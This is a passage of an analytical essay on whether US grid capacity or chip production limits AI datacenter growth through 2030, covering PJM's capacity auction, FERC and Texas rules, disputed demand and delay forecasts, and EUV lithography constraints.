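PJM holds an annual capacity auction, in which it pays plants to be available. In its auction for 2027/2028, held in December 2025, it bought 134,478 MW of accredited capacity, about 6,517 MW (4.6%) less than the roughly 140,995 MW it needed. Elsewhere, the June report puts the shortfall at about 6.6 GW. The reserve margin was 14.4%, against a target of about 20% that PJM sets so that it should run short of power only once in ten years. The shortfall in megawatts doesn't follow directly from these two percentages, because the target is a percentage of installed rather than accredited capacity.

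A lack of power plants may not explain the whole gap. The auction reached a temporary price cap, and Mahesh and colleagues say the cap pushed the margin below target. They also argue that PJM's forecast of datacenter demand is too high. If it is, part of the deficit that their colleagues called "physical" three months later is a forecasting error.

Negative headroom doesn't by itself stop a datacenter from connecting. PJM (2026) has no interconnection queue for large customers and relies on utilities to report expected demand. Its independent market monitor wanted such a queue, so that large customers would wait until there was enough generation and transmission. RTO Insider reported that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, denied the monitor's complaint. A shortage in PJM can therefore raise prices and reduce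 reserves while datacenters keep connecting.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add 21 GW of datacenters in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If datacenters took all new accredited capacity, the grid could support about 71% of the 2026 additions. If the grid added 20 GW of accredited capacity a year, it could support only 24% of the 2030 additions. Factories and other customers also need some of that supply. SemiAnalysis concludes that grid headroom, already near zero, will turn negative by 2027 and that behind-the-meter plants will power well over half of new US datacenters from 2028.

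The evidence for a shortfall is much stronger for 2030 than for 2026. A grid needs enough capacity to cover what datacenters draw at its peak hour, which is usually less than their maximum. If new sites drew 70% of their maximum at that hour, the datacenters added in 2026 would need just under 15 GW before reserves, about what SemiAnalysis expects the grid to add. Those added in 2030 would still need about 59 GW. The 2030 shortfall therefore depends mostly on whether companies can build and equip 84 GW of datacenters in a year.

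SemiAnalysis's forecast of a power shortfall has some outside support. The 2025 assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, found that 13 of 23 areas face possible shortfalls, though over the next decade rather than by 2027.

### Federal connection rules

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW. One question in the proceeding, docket RM26-4, was whether customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is under stress should get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days. According to FERC, another was whether large customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

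Two months later, FERC ruled on co-location, in which a datacenter connects directly to a power plant that also serves the grid. It ordered PJM to create three transmission services for co-located customers willing to limit what they take from the grid, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) describes. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that interim service lets a site open sooner by drawing interruptible power while it waits for grid upgrades. The other two let a customer contract for a set amount of grid power, either firm or interruptible.

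The order also told PJM to limit, for large customers, a practice that let customers subtract on-site generation from the demand on which they pay for grid service. The National Law Review reported that FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026. FERC also set terms for the three services but accepted only part of PJM's compliance plan, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

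Both federal initiatives began before SemiAnalysis published its March and June 2026 articles, so the articles cannot have prompted them. PJM bases its forecasts on what utilities submit, and its market monitor runs its own simulations. SemiAnalysis used figures from both PJM and the monitor, so any similarity between its numbers and theirs is not evidence that the firm influenced policy.

On June 18, FERC issued separate orders to the regional grid operators instead of a national rule, because the chairman thought this would be quicker, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. The operators had to explain by July 20 how they would secure enough generation and respond in substance by August 17.

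FERC had also approved a faster review of new power plants in PJM on June 9. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* that PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years. Twenty plants of the minimum size would add 5 GW of nameplate capacity, which is less than the auction shortfall, though larger plants would add more. Few of the plants are likely to open before 2029.

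Faster studies also don't address PJM's main problem, if SemiAnalysis has diagnosed it correctly. About 57 GW of projects there have finished their studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, mostly because of permits, equipment delays and financing.

PJM has had more trouble with rules for datacenters. It withdrew one plan to curtail large customers that lacked their own capacity after stakeholders uniformly opposed it. A later version would have required these customers to bring their own new capacity or accept curtailment. On October 9, FERC rejected most of that version because it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

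On November 16, PJM made a new proposal, Fast Energization, which would study power plants and large customers together, cut the expected time from two years to one, and require earlier proof that projects are serious. PJM (2026) asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that the other grid operators' filings dealt with flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. Corporate electricity buyers already oppose PJM's plan. Writing for their association in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argues that one "mega queue" would slow both new plants and new customers.

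### Texas: quick to connect, quick to stop

Texas can act faster because ERCOT's grid lies within one state and largely outside FERC's authority. Senate Bill 6 (SB6), a 2025 law, lets the state curtail large customers' electricity use. It also requires a review before a datacenter takes power from a plant that the grid already relies on. State regulators can approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions.

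ERCOT is also replacing its one-by-one studies of large customers with group studies, starting with a round called Batch Zero. The rules took effect on July 11, 2026, and limit how much power each site can draw from the grid.

| Arrangement | Source of power | Limit on grid use |
|---|---|---|
| Net metering with an existing plant | A plant operating before September 2025, plus the grid | Regulators may require cuts in emergencies |
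| Withdrawal-limited private network | New on-site generation, plus the grid | A fixed cap, such as 100 MW for a 1,000 MW site |
| Provisional controllable load | The grid alone | ERCOT can order cuts, such as from 150 MW to 100 MW, until it has enough transmission |

SemiAnalysis counted about 2,885 MW of announced projects at existing plants. The largest is a 1,200 MW Amazon site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant.

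The state changed course in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every datacenter request in ERCOT's queue (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit covered more than 400 sites (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), and new connections stopped while it was under way. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to issue no datacenter permits until the audits of electricity and water use were complete (Lee, 2026, *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits*).

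In October the dispute shifted to whether Texas was enforcing the order. Two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after it was issued (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ replied that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Texas later suspended 17 construction permits and closed an automated approval portal (Tom's Hardware, *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*). ERCOT had aimed to finish its audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

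*Abbott freezes all state permits for data centers* (RGV Business Journal, 2026) reported that the freeze also covers off-grid projects, which complicates SemiAnalysis's forecast. In June the firm wrote that many leading developers were planning campuses of 5 GW or more in Texas because permits for on-site gas were easier to get there. In March it called the state's ability to change rules quickly a "durable and investable" advantage. Abbott used that ability to close both the grid and off-grid routes to power within seven weeks. SemiAnalysis doesn't think such measures will stop the buildout, judging by the title of an article listed in its *Sitemap* (2026), *Everyone Says Datacenter Moratoriums Are Killing the US Buildout. We disagree*.

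### Who raised household bills?

Mahesh and colleagues expected average bills in PJM to be about 15% higher in 2026 than before the AI boom, while prices in Texas had stayed roughly stable. Both regions were adding many datacenters, so they concluded that "the fault is government policy, not AI". They wrote the article with ADM Investor Services, a futures brokerage.

Most of the PJM increase comes from the capacity auction. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day in 2024/25 to $270 the next year, then to a cap of $329. Mahesh and colleagues convert the capped price into a monthly bill for a household that uses 880 kWh and whose average demand is 40% of its peak:

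$329 ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.4 × 0.88 MWh ≈ $30 a month

The old price would have cost the same household less than $3, so the increase is about $27.

They object that PJM sets the demand side of the auction itself. It builds a demand curve from its own load forecast, and near the clearing point a few extra gigawatts can raise the price sharply. PJM cut its datacenter forecast by 800 MW in 2024 and by another 1.1 GW in 2025. Texas has no capacity auction. Its power plants recover their costs when real-time prices spike, so an inflated forecast doesn't add directly to bills.

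PJM's market monitor recalculated the results of the 2025/26 capacity auction and blamed datacenters for most of the cost. Without any datacenters in the forecast, capacity payments would have been $9.33 billion, or 64%, lower. If the forecast had included only the datacenters already running, payments would have been $7.74 billion lower. About 83% of the added cost therefore came from datacenters that PJM expected but that were not yet operating.

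That result partly supports both sides. Datacenter growth caused the price increase in the sense that prices would have been far lower without it, and PJM's design made customers pay for the growth before it happened. The high price is an early warning of a real shortage if the datacenters open on time, but otherwise households have paid for a forecasting error. Mahesh and colleagues go too far in clearing AI entirely, and the comparison with Texas is inconclusive because the two regions also differ in fuel, weather and how easily developers can build power plants.

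Electricity bills also include costs other than capacity. Consumer advocates from five states argue that FERC's June order leaves PJM households at risk of paying for transmission upgrades for datacenters (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Energy Department wants PJM to track which projects open, shrink or disappear, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Masley argues in *Data centers & electricity* that datacenters had not raised prices nationally as of 2025, and that residents can't easily separate the local effect of datacenters from the effects of inflation and fuel costs.

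### Are the demand forecasts too high?

Developers can ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, so one datacenter may appear in more than one forecast. PJM's *Planning* projects up to about 30 GW of datacenter growth between 2025 and 2030 and names double-counting as a risk. Requests grew even faster in Texas, where ERCOT in April 2025 projected 77.9 GW of possible datacenter demand by 2030, up from 29.6 GW a year earlier. The next month, ERCOT counted ordinary requests at 49.8% of their stated size and those backed by a company officer at 55.4%, and assumed every project would open 180 days late. Applying those percentages to the whole projection would leave about 39–43 GW.

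Newer evidence from PJM also shows how much a headroom estimate can change with the demand forecast. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW of backstop generation for datacenters. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 MW, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. The purchase covers only the gap between demand and supply, so cutting it by 91% would not mean demand had fallen by 91%.

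SemiAnalysis agrees that queues and official forecasts overstate demand. It says its own building-by-building forecast avoids the problem, partly by removing large campuses with no credible sign of development. The firm also disputes claims that much of the capacity planned for 2026 has been canceled.

Its forecast for 2030 would still require a very large supply of chips. If annual US additions rose steadily from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, they would total about 260 GW over the five years. If Epoch AI's worldwide total of about 30 GW at the end of 2025 kept growing at the IEA's 50% a year, it would reach about 230 GW by the end of 2030. The US forecast therefore requires considerably faster growth, even if some of the new datacenters are used for work other than AI.

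### Flexible datacenters

A grid that is short only at peak hours may need fewer new plants if datacenters draw less power from it then. They can move work to another time or place, discharge batteries or run backup generators. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, Savalia (2026) argues that customers prepared to do this will get power sooner. SemiAnalysis thinks this flexibility could free "tens of GWs", but expects commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption, and it favors on-site power in the near term.

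AI datacenters' tolerance for interruptions helps SemiAnalysis's case for on-site power, but it also supports flexibility. SemiAnalysis reports that many of Meta's own AI datacenters aim for only 99% availability, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year. Such a site could instead accept 88 hours of curtailment from the grid. The lost revenue would be about $100 million a year per gigawatt if a gigawatt earns $10 billion a year, or $1 billion at SemiAnalysis's highest estimate of $100 billion. An on-site plant costs about $5 billion. But flexibility still requires a grid connection, and a utility short of transformers and breakers may not be able to provide one for years.

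Datacenters also have to time their cuts to suit the grid. On July 22, 2026, a routine transmission disturbance led datacenters in PJM to switch nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own generators without warning. It was the largest such event in PJM's history and affected voltage and frequency across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States. PJM (2026) has since asked FERC to approve rules that would keep datacenters connected through such disturbances.

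## Whether power or chips limit AI in 2026 and after

A grid with no spare capacity would limit AI's growth only if developers had no other source of power and had enough chips to use more. In March 2026, three months before SemiAnalysis published its grid findings, Dylan Patel argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that chips were becoming the tighter limit again. When the interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether developers could scale power arbitrarily, Dylan Patel answered, "Not arbitrarily, but yes," and said that power equipment has much simpler supply chains than chips.

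### From packaging to lithography

Patel describes a series of bottlenecks. Around 2023 it was advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. In 2024 and 2025 it was power and datacenters. Memory and the most advanced processors come next, then the factories (fabs) that make them. By 2028 or 2029, he expects the limit to be the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest layers of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

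The order mostly reflects how long each input takes to expand. A datacenter can take less than a year to build, while a fab takes two to three. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, so new ones will add little supply before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, chipmakers have nowhere to put many more EUV tools. AI companies used to get around chip shortages by taking capacity from phones and PCs. But Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC, the leading maker of advanced processors, and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker, so less capacity is left to take.

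In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report from the same month, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote that the industry was already "firmly in the silicon shortage phase." The scarcest processors are made with TSMC's N3 process. AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and would take 86% in 2027. Moving a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, those wafers would supply about 2 GW, a tenth of the capacity he expected the United States to add that year.

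Those GPUs would also need memory. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free only about 3% of the memory that buyers want.

### How many gigawatts EUV tools allow

A pass is one exposure of a whole wafer by an EUV tool. Patel calculates how many passes it takes to make enough Rubin chips for a gigawatt of critical IT power, and how many passes the world's EUV tools could complete in a year.

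| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for N3 wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million per GW |
| All passes | Add 6,000 wafers of older processors and 170,000 of memory | About 2 million per GW |
| Output of one tool | 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | 591,300 passes a year |
| Tools needed | 2 million ÷ 591,300 | 3.4 per GW, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
| Tools in 2030 | 250–300 today, plus 70 in 2026, rising to about 100 a year | About 700 |
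| Maximum AI chip output | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 GW a year |

The 200 GW estimate is too high because it assumes that every tool makes chips for AI, when phones, PCs and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. It also counts tools delivered during 2030 as if they ran all year. However, Patel ignores improvements in tool speed, which would raise the estimate. If the average tool handled 20% more wafers an hour, the maximum would be 240 GW.

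The number of wafers needed for a gigawatt of chips can also vary. Patel suggests that designers could double the power a chip uses per square millimeter and get perhaps 20% more performance. The same 700 EUV tools would then produce chips that need 400 GW instead of 200 GW. EUV tools therefore limit computing more firmly than they limit the power chips use, and a chip shortage could increase the demand for power.

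Whether EUV tools become the limit depends on how much AI companies buy. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week, or 52 GW a year, about a quarter of the maximum the tools could support. Patel expects a conflict because Musk wants 100 GW a year in space, and Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these goals add up to 256 GW a year, but they are ambitions rather than orders. SemiAnalysis's June forecast of 84 GW of new US datacenters in 2030 implies about 120 GW worldwide if the US share stays near 70%. The tools would limit that growth only if less than about 60% of their output went to AI.

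### What a higher power price shows

Patel puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. If the price of power doubled, the cost would rise to about $1.50. The figures in SemiAnalysis's 2024 example give nearly the same answer:

1.389 kW × $0.083 per kWh ≈ $0.115 an hour

Electricity is therefore about 8% of the cost, and doubling its price would raise the total to about $1.52 an hour. Some AI labs had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s, so the extra 12 cents would not deter them.

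Patel similarly argues that generators costing $3,500 per kilowatt, instead of $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant, would add only a few cents an hour to the cost of a GPU. At the Shackelford campus's ratio of generators to IT power, each H100 needs about 2.3 kW of generating capacity, so the extra cost is about $4,600. Spread over 15 years, that is 3.5 cents an hour before interest. If the operator had to recover it within the GPU's five-year life, it would be about 10 cents an hour.

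These sums show that AI companies will pay for expensive power and outbid other customers, but not that a plant, a permit or an electrician will arrive in time. Patel himself expects EUV tools to become the tightest limit, even though the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the gigawatt's total cost of roughly $50 billion. *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) puts transformers, breakers and batteries at less than 10% of a datacenter's construction cost, but one late part can hold up the whole project.

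The better argument that power is easier to expand than chip production is that buyers have more alternatives. For chips, ASML has no competitor, and its supply chain includes more than 10,000 suppliers. Many companies make gas-fueled generating equipment, and Patel expects engines, smaller turbines, fuel cells and solar with batteries each to supply tens of gigawatts.

All of them need workers, and Patel calls labor "a humongous constraint". His interviewer recalled that about 5,000 people were working on OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, at its peak. Building 100 GW at that rate would take more than 400,000 people. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He also expects developers to have more of each datacenter assembled in Asian factories, including whole rows of servers with their wiring and cooling.

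### Can the grid be full without limiting AI?

Patel's confidence in March about power is compatible with the firm's June finding if the grid limits connections without limiting AI, because developers who can't connect would generate their own power at a higher cost. He expected about half of new capacity to be behind the meter by the end of the decade, a lower share than the June report forecast.

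This reading requires on-site generation to grow very fast. If the 84 GW forecast for 2030 is IT power, half of it (42 GW) would need about 69 GW of generators in one year at the Shackelford ratio. That is nearly as much as all the firm orders SemiAnalysis had counted by September 2026.

Whether power or chips limit AI also depends on permits. When his interviewer raised them, Patel said that in Texas "you can skip a lot of this red tape". Six months later, Texas froze datacenter permits, including those for off-grid sites.

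Grid operators keep plants for a few hours of extreme demand. Patel also argued that adding enough batteries or peaking plants to cover those hours would free 20% of the US grid for datacenters, which his interviewer put at 200 GW. The June report forecasts that new batteries will add little accredited capacity, which makes his estimate look optimistic. If the grid can't supply that extra power, AI's growth depends even more on plants built at datacenters.

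### The dispute over delays in 2026

Early in 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30–50% of the large datacenter capacity due worldwide that year would not open by the end of December. It counted 16 GW across about 140 projects. Only 5 GW was under construction, and such sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as the causes.

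The prediction became more dramatic as it spread. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures, which showed 12 GW due and about a third of it under construction. Wilkins summarized Bloomberg's report as saying that about half of the US datacenters planned for 2026 would be delayed or canceled. But in February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had reported only nine canceled projects in Sightline's database. Even if half of the 16 GW slipped, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025.

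*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), SemiAnalysis's June reply, argued that Sightline's total relied heavily on speculative projects. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site. SemiAnalysis dates such projects to 2028 or later. It also counted more than 5 GW under construction by just two hyperscalers. Over six months, it had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1% for hyperscalers' own North American sites and by less than 5% for rented ones.

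Knuhtsen and colleagues do describe real delays. The cloud company Nebius was due to have 100 MW running in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but had about 25 MW in mid-December. They also moved their forecast for first power at Project Jupiter to 2029 because the site had no gas pipeline. By September, SemiAnalysis expected gas there in spring 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a 2029 start and shows how much its forecast for a single site can change.

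SemiAnalysis has the better argument about which datacenters to count. Sightline's database covers sites announced since 2024, but Knuhtsen and colleagues say a datacenter can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so the database may be missing many of the sites most likely to open in 2026. But a forecast's stability isn't evidence that it is accurate. The June article also played down moratoriums because they mostly affected places with few planned datacenters. Two months later, Texas, which has many planned datacenters, stopped new grid connections.

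Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, has broader doubts about the buildout. In March, he wrote in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that only 33% of announced US capacity was under active development, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie (*The AI Industry Is Lying To You*). In May, he questioned whether gigawatts of new capacity were opening each quarter. He searched for completed sites and found that most had taken 18 to 24 months or longer and that nobody had finished a 1 GW campus. Microsoft reported adding about a gigawatt a quarter, but he could trace at most 342 MW at its two best-known new sites. He concluded that about two million of the three million Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped were sitting in warehouses. If so, chips would be plentiful and datacenters would be the limit.

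A search of public announcements will miss leased buildings and converted older datacenters. Zitron's accounting check also points to more capacity than he found. He equates a $400 million rise in quarterly depreciation to about 230 MW of new GPUs. Microsoft's depreciation rose by $969 million in the quarter he cites, which implies about 560 MW by the same method. That is more than the 500 MW he thought Microsoft could have added in a year, but well short of the gigawatt it reported. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has since passed 1 GW.

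### The forecast for 2027

SemiAnalysis expects construction to accelerate. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 19, 2026) forecasts that developers will add more than 50 GW in 2027, about as much as the whole world had built by the end of 2024. It responds to Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter, who had called SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW on a "hunch".

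The 50 GW figure is worldwide. At a conference on October 23, Patel forecast nearly 50 GW globally for 2027, with about 35 GW of that in the United States, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether the 43 GW in its reply to Gerstner is a US or worldwide figure. That number is well above Patel's US forecast, so it was probably an earlier worldwide forecast that the firm has since raised by about a sixth.

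Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that just 40 campuses, all in advanced construction, account for more than 24 GW due in 2027. Most already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Gerstner's guess would therefore be right only if many of those campuses were delayed or almost nothing opened elsewhere. If 26% of the 50 GW ran late, the same share Sightline found for 2025, 37 GW would still open. But satellite images of cooling equipment don't show whether a site has fuel or a working grid connection.

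Money may be a greater obstacle. Patel told the conference that a gigawatt now costs more than $60 billion, up from about $40 billion in 2024. At that price, 50 GW would cost $3 trillion, including the chips. In March he had put spending across the whole supply chain at about $1 trillion for 2026. Some of the cost of the 2027 sites falls in other years, but spending would still have to rise steeply. 华尔街见闻 reports that companies other than hyperscalers account for nearly half of construction demand and struggle to borrow unless a hyperscaler commits to buying the capacity. Some newer cloud companies pay almost 15% on unsecured bonds.

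Chips could also limit the buildout. The October report, subtitled "The Shortage Could Move to Chips", says memory and processors may become the top constraint in 2027–28. The N3 figures make that plausible. Smartphones are the largest user after AI, so their 437,000 wafers must be between half and all of the 40% that AI doesn't take in 2026, which puts total N3 output between 1.1 and 2.2 million wafers. If AI got 86% of the same output in 2027, it would have enough for 17–34 GW of Rubin chips. The chips might still suffice, because TSMC is adding N3 capacity, Blackwell chips use an older process, and some of the 50 GW will serve ordinary computing.

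### Which is scarcer now?

SemiAnalysis has not given a consistent answer for 2026. In March it said the silicon shortage had arrived. In October, 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了* reported that the firm saw a slight surplus of GPUs, which were easier to get than datacenter power capacity, and that by 2028 the surplus could be in datacenters instead. At the conference the same month, Patel called the substrates that chips sit on one of the most serious constraints, and said substrates and memory were harder to expand quickly than power.

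Some of the evidence in March was consistent with a shortage of either chips or power. Chiam and colleagues pointed to rising GPU rental prices and cloud companies with no small clusters left to rent. Both show a shortage of installed, running GPUs, which could come from too few chips or too few buildings with power.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that they began arranging power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. The binding constraint in 2026 probably differs from one buyer to another. Companies that planned that far ahead may well be short of chips, while newer ones can get GPUs but have nowhere to run them.

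Independent analysts disagree about whether chips will still be in short supply in 2028. According to 鲍's *AI瓶颈大辩论*, Ben Bajarin predicted in September that 2027 would be the tightest year for chip supply and that demand would still exceed supply by 5–10% in 2028. Jay Goldberg expected a glut in 2028, when many new fabs open. Goldberg also warned that buyers short of chips often place duplicate orders and cancel them once supply improves. If that is happening now, chip orders overstate demand, much as requests for grid connections do.

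### Datacenters in space

Musk has proposed putting datacenters in orbit, where sunlight could supply abundant power. In March, Patel said this would not make sense this decade. If chip production is the limit, moving chips to space doesn't increase the supply. Launching them could take six months, a tenth of a GPU's five-year useful life. About 15% of newly installed Blackwell GPUs need someone to reseat or replace them, which is much harder in orbit. Satellites would also need laser links that cost more than the optical connections used on the ground. In return, free power would save perhaps 10–15% of a cluster's cost.

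龙 reports that in a later interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, Patel predicted that less than 1% of new computing capacity would go into space in 2030, but more than half would in 2040. He reasoned that power on the ground would become scarce as AI grew toward a terawatt. On this view, power becomes the tighter limit again once chip production catches up, which Patel had said in March might happen by 2035.

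The forecast for 2040 is much weaker than the one for 2030. It holds only if chipmakers remove their own bottleneck, power on the ground runs short, and launches and repairs in orbit become cheap enough to compete. In March, when his interviewer asked about Chinese chip production in 2035, Patel said the error bars that far out were so large that it was hard to make an estimate.
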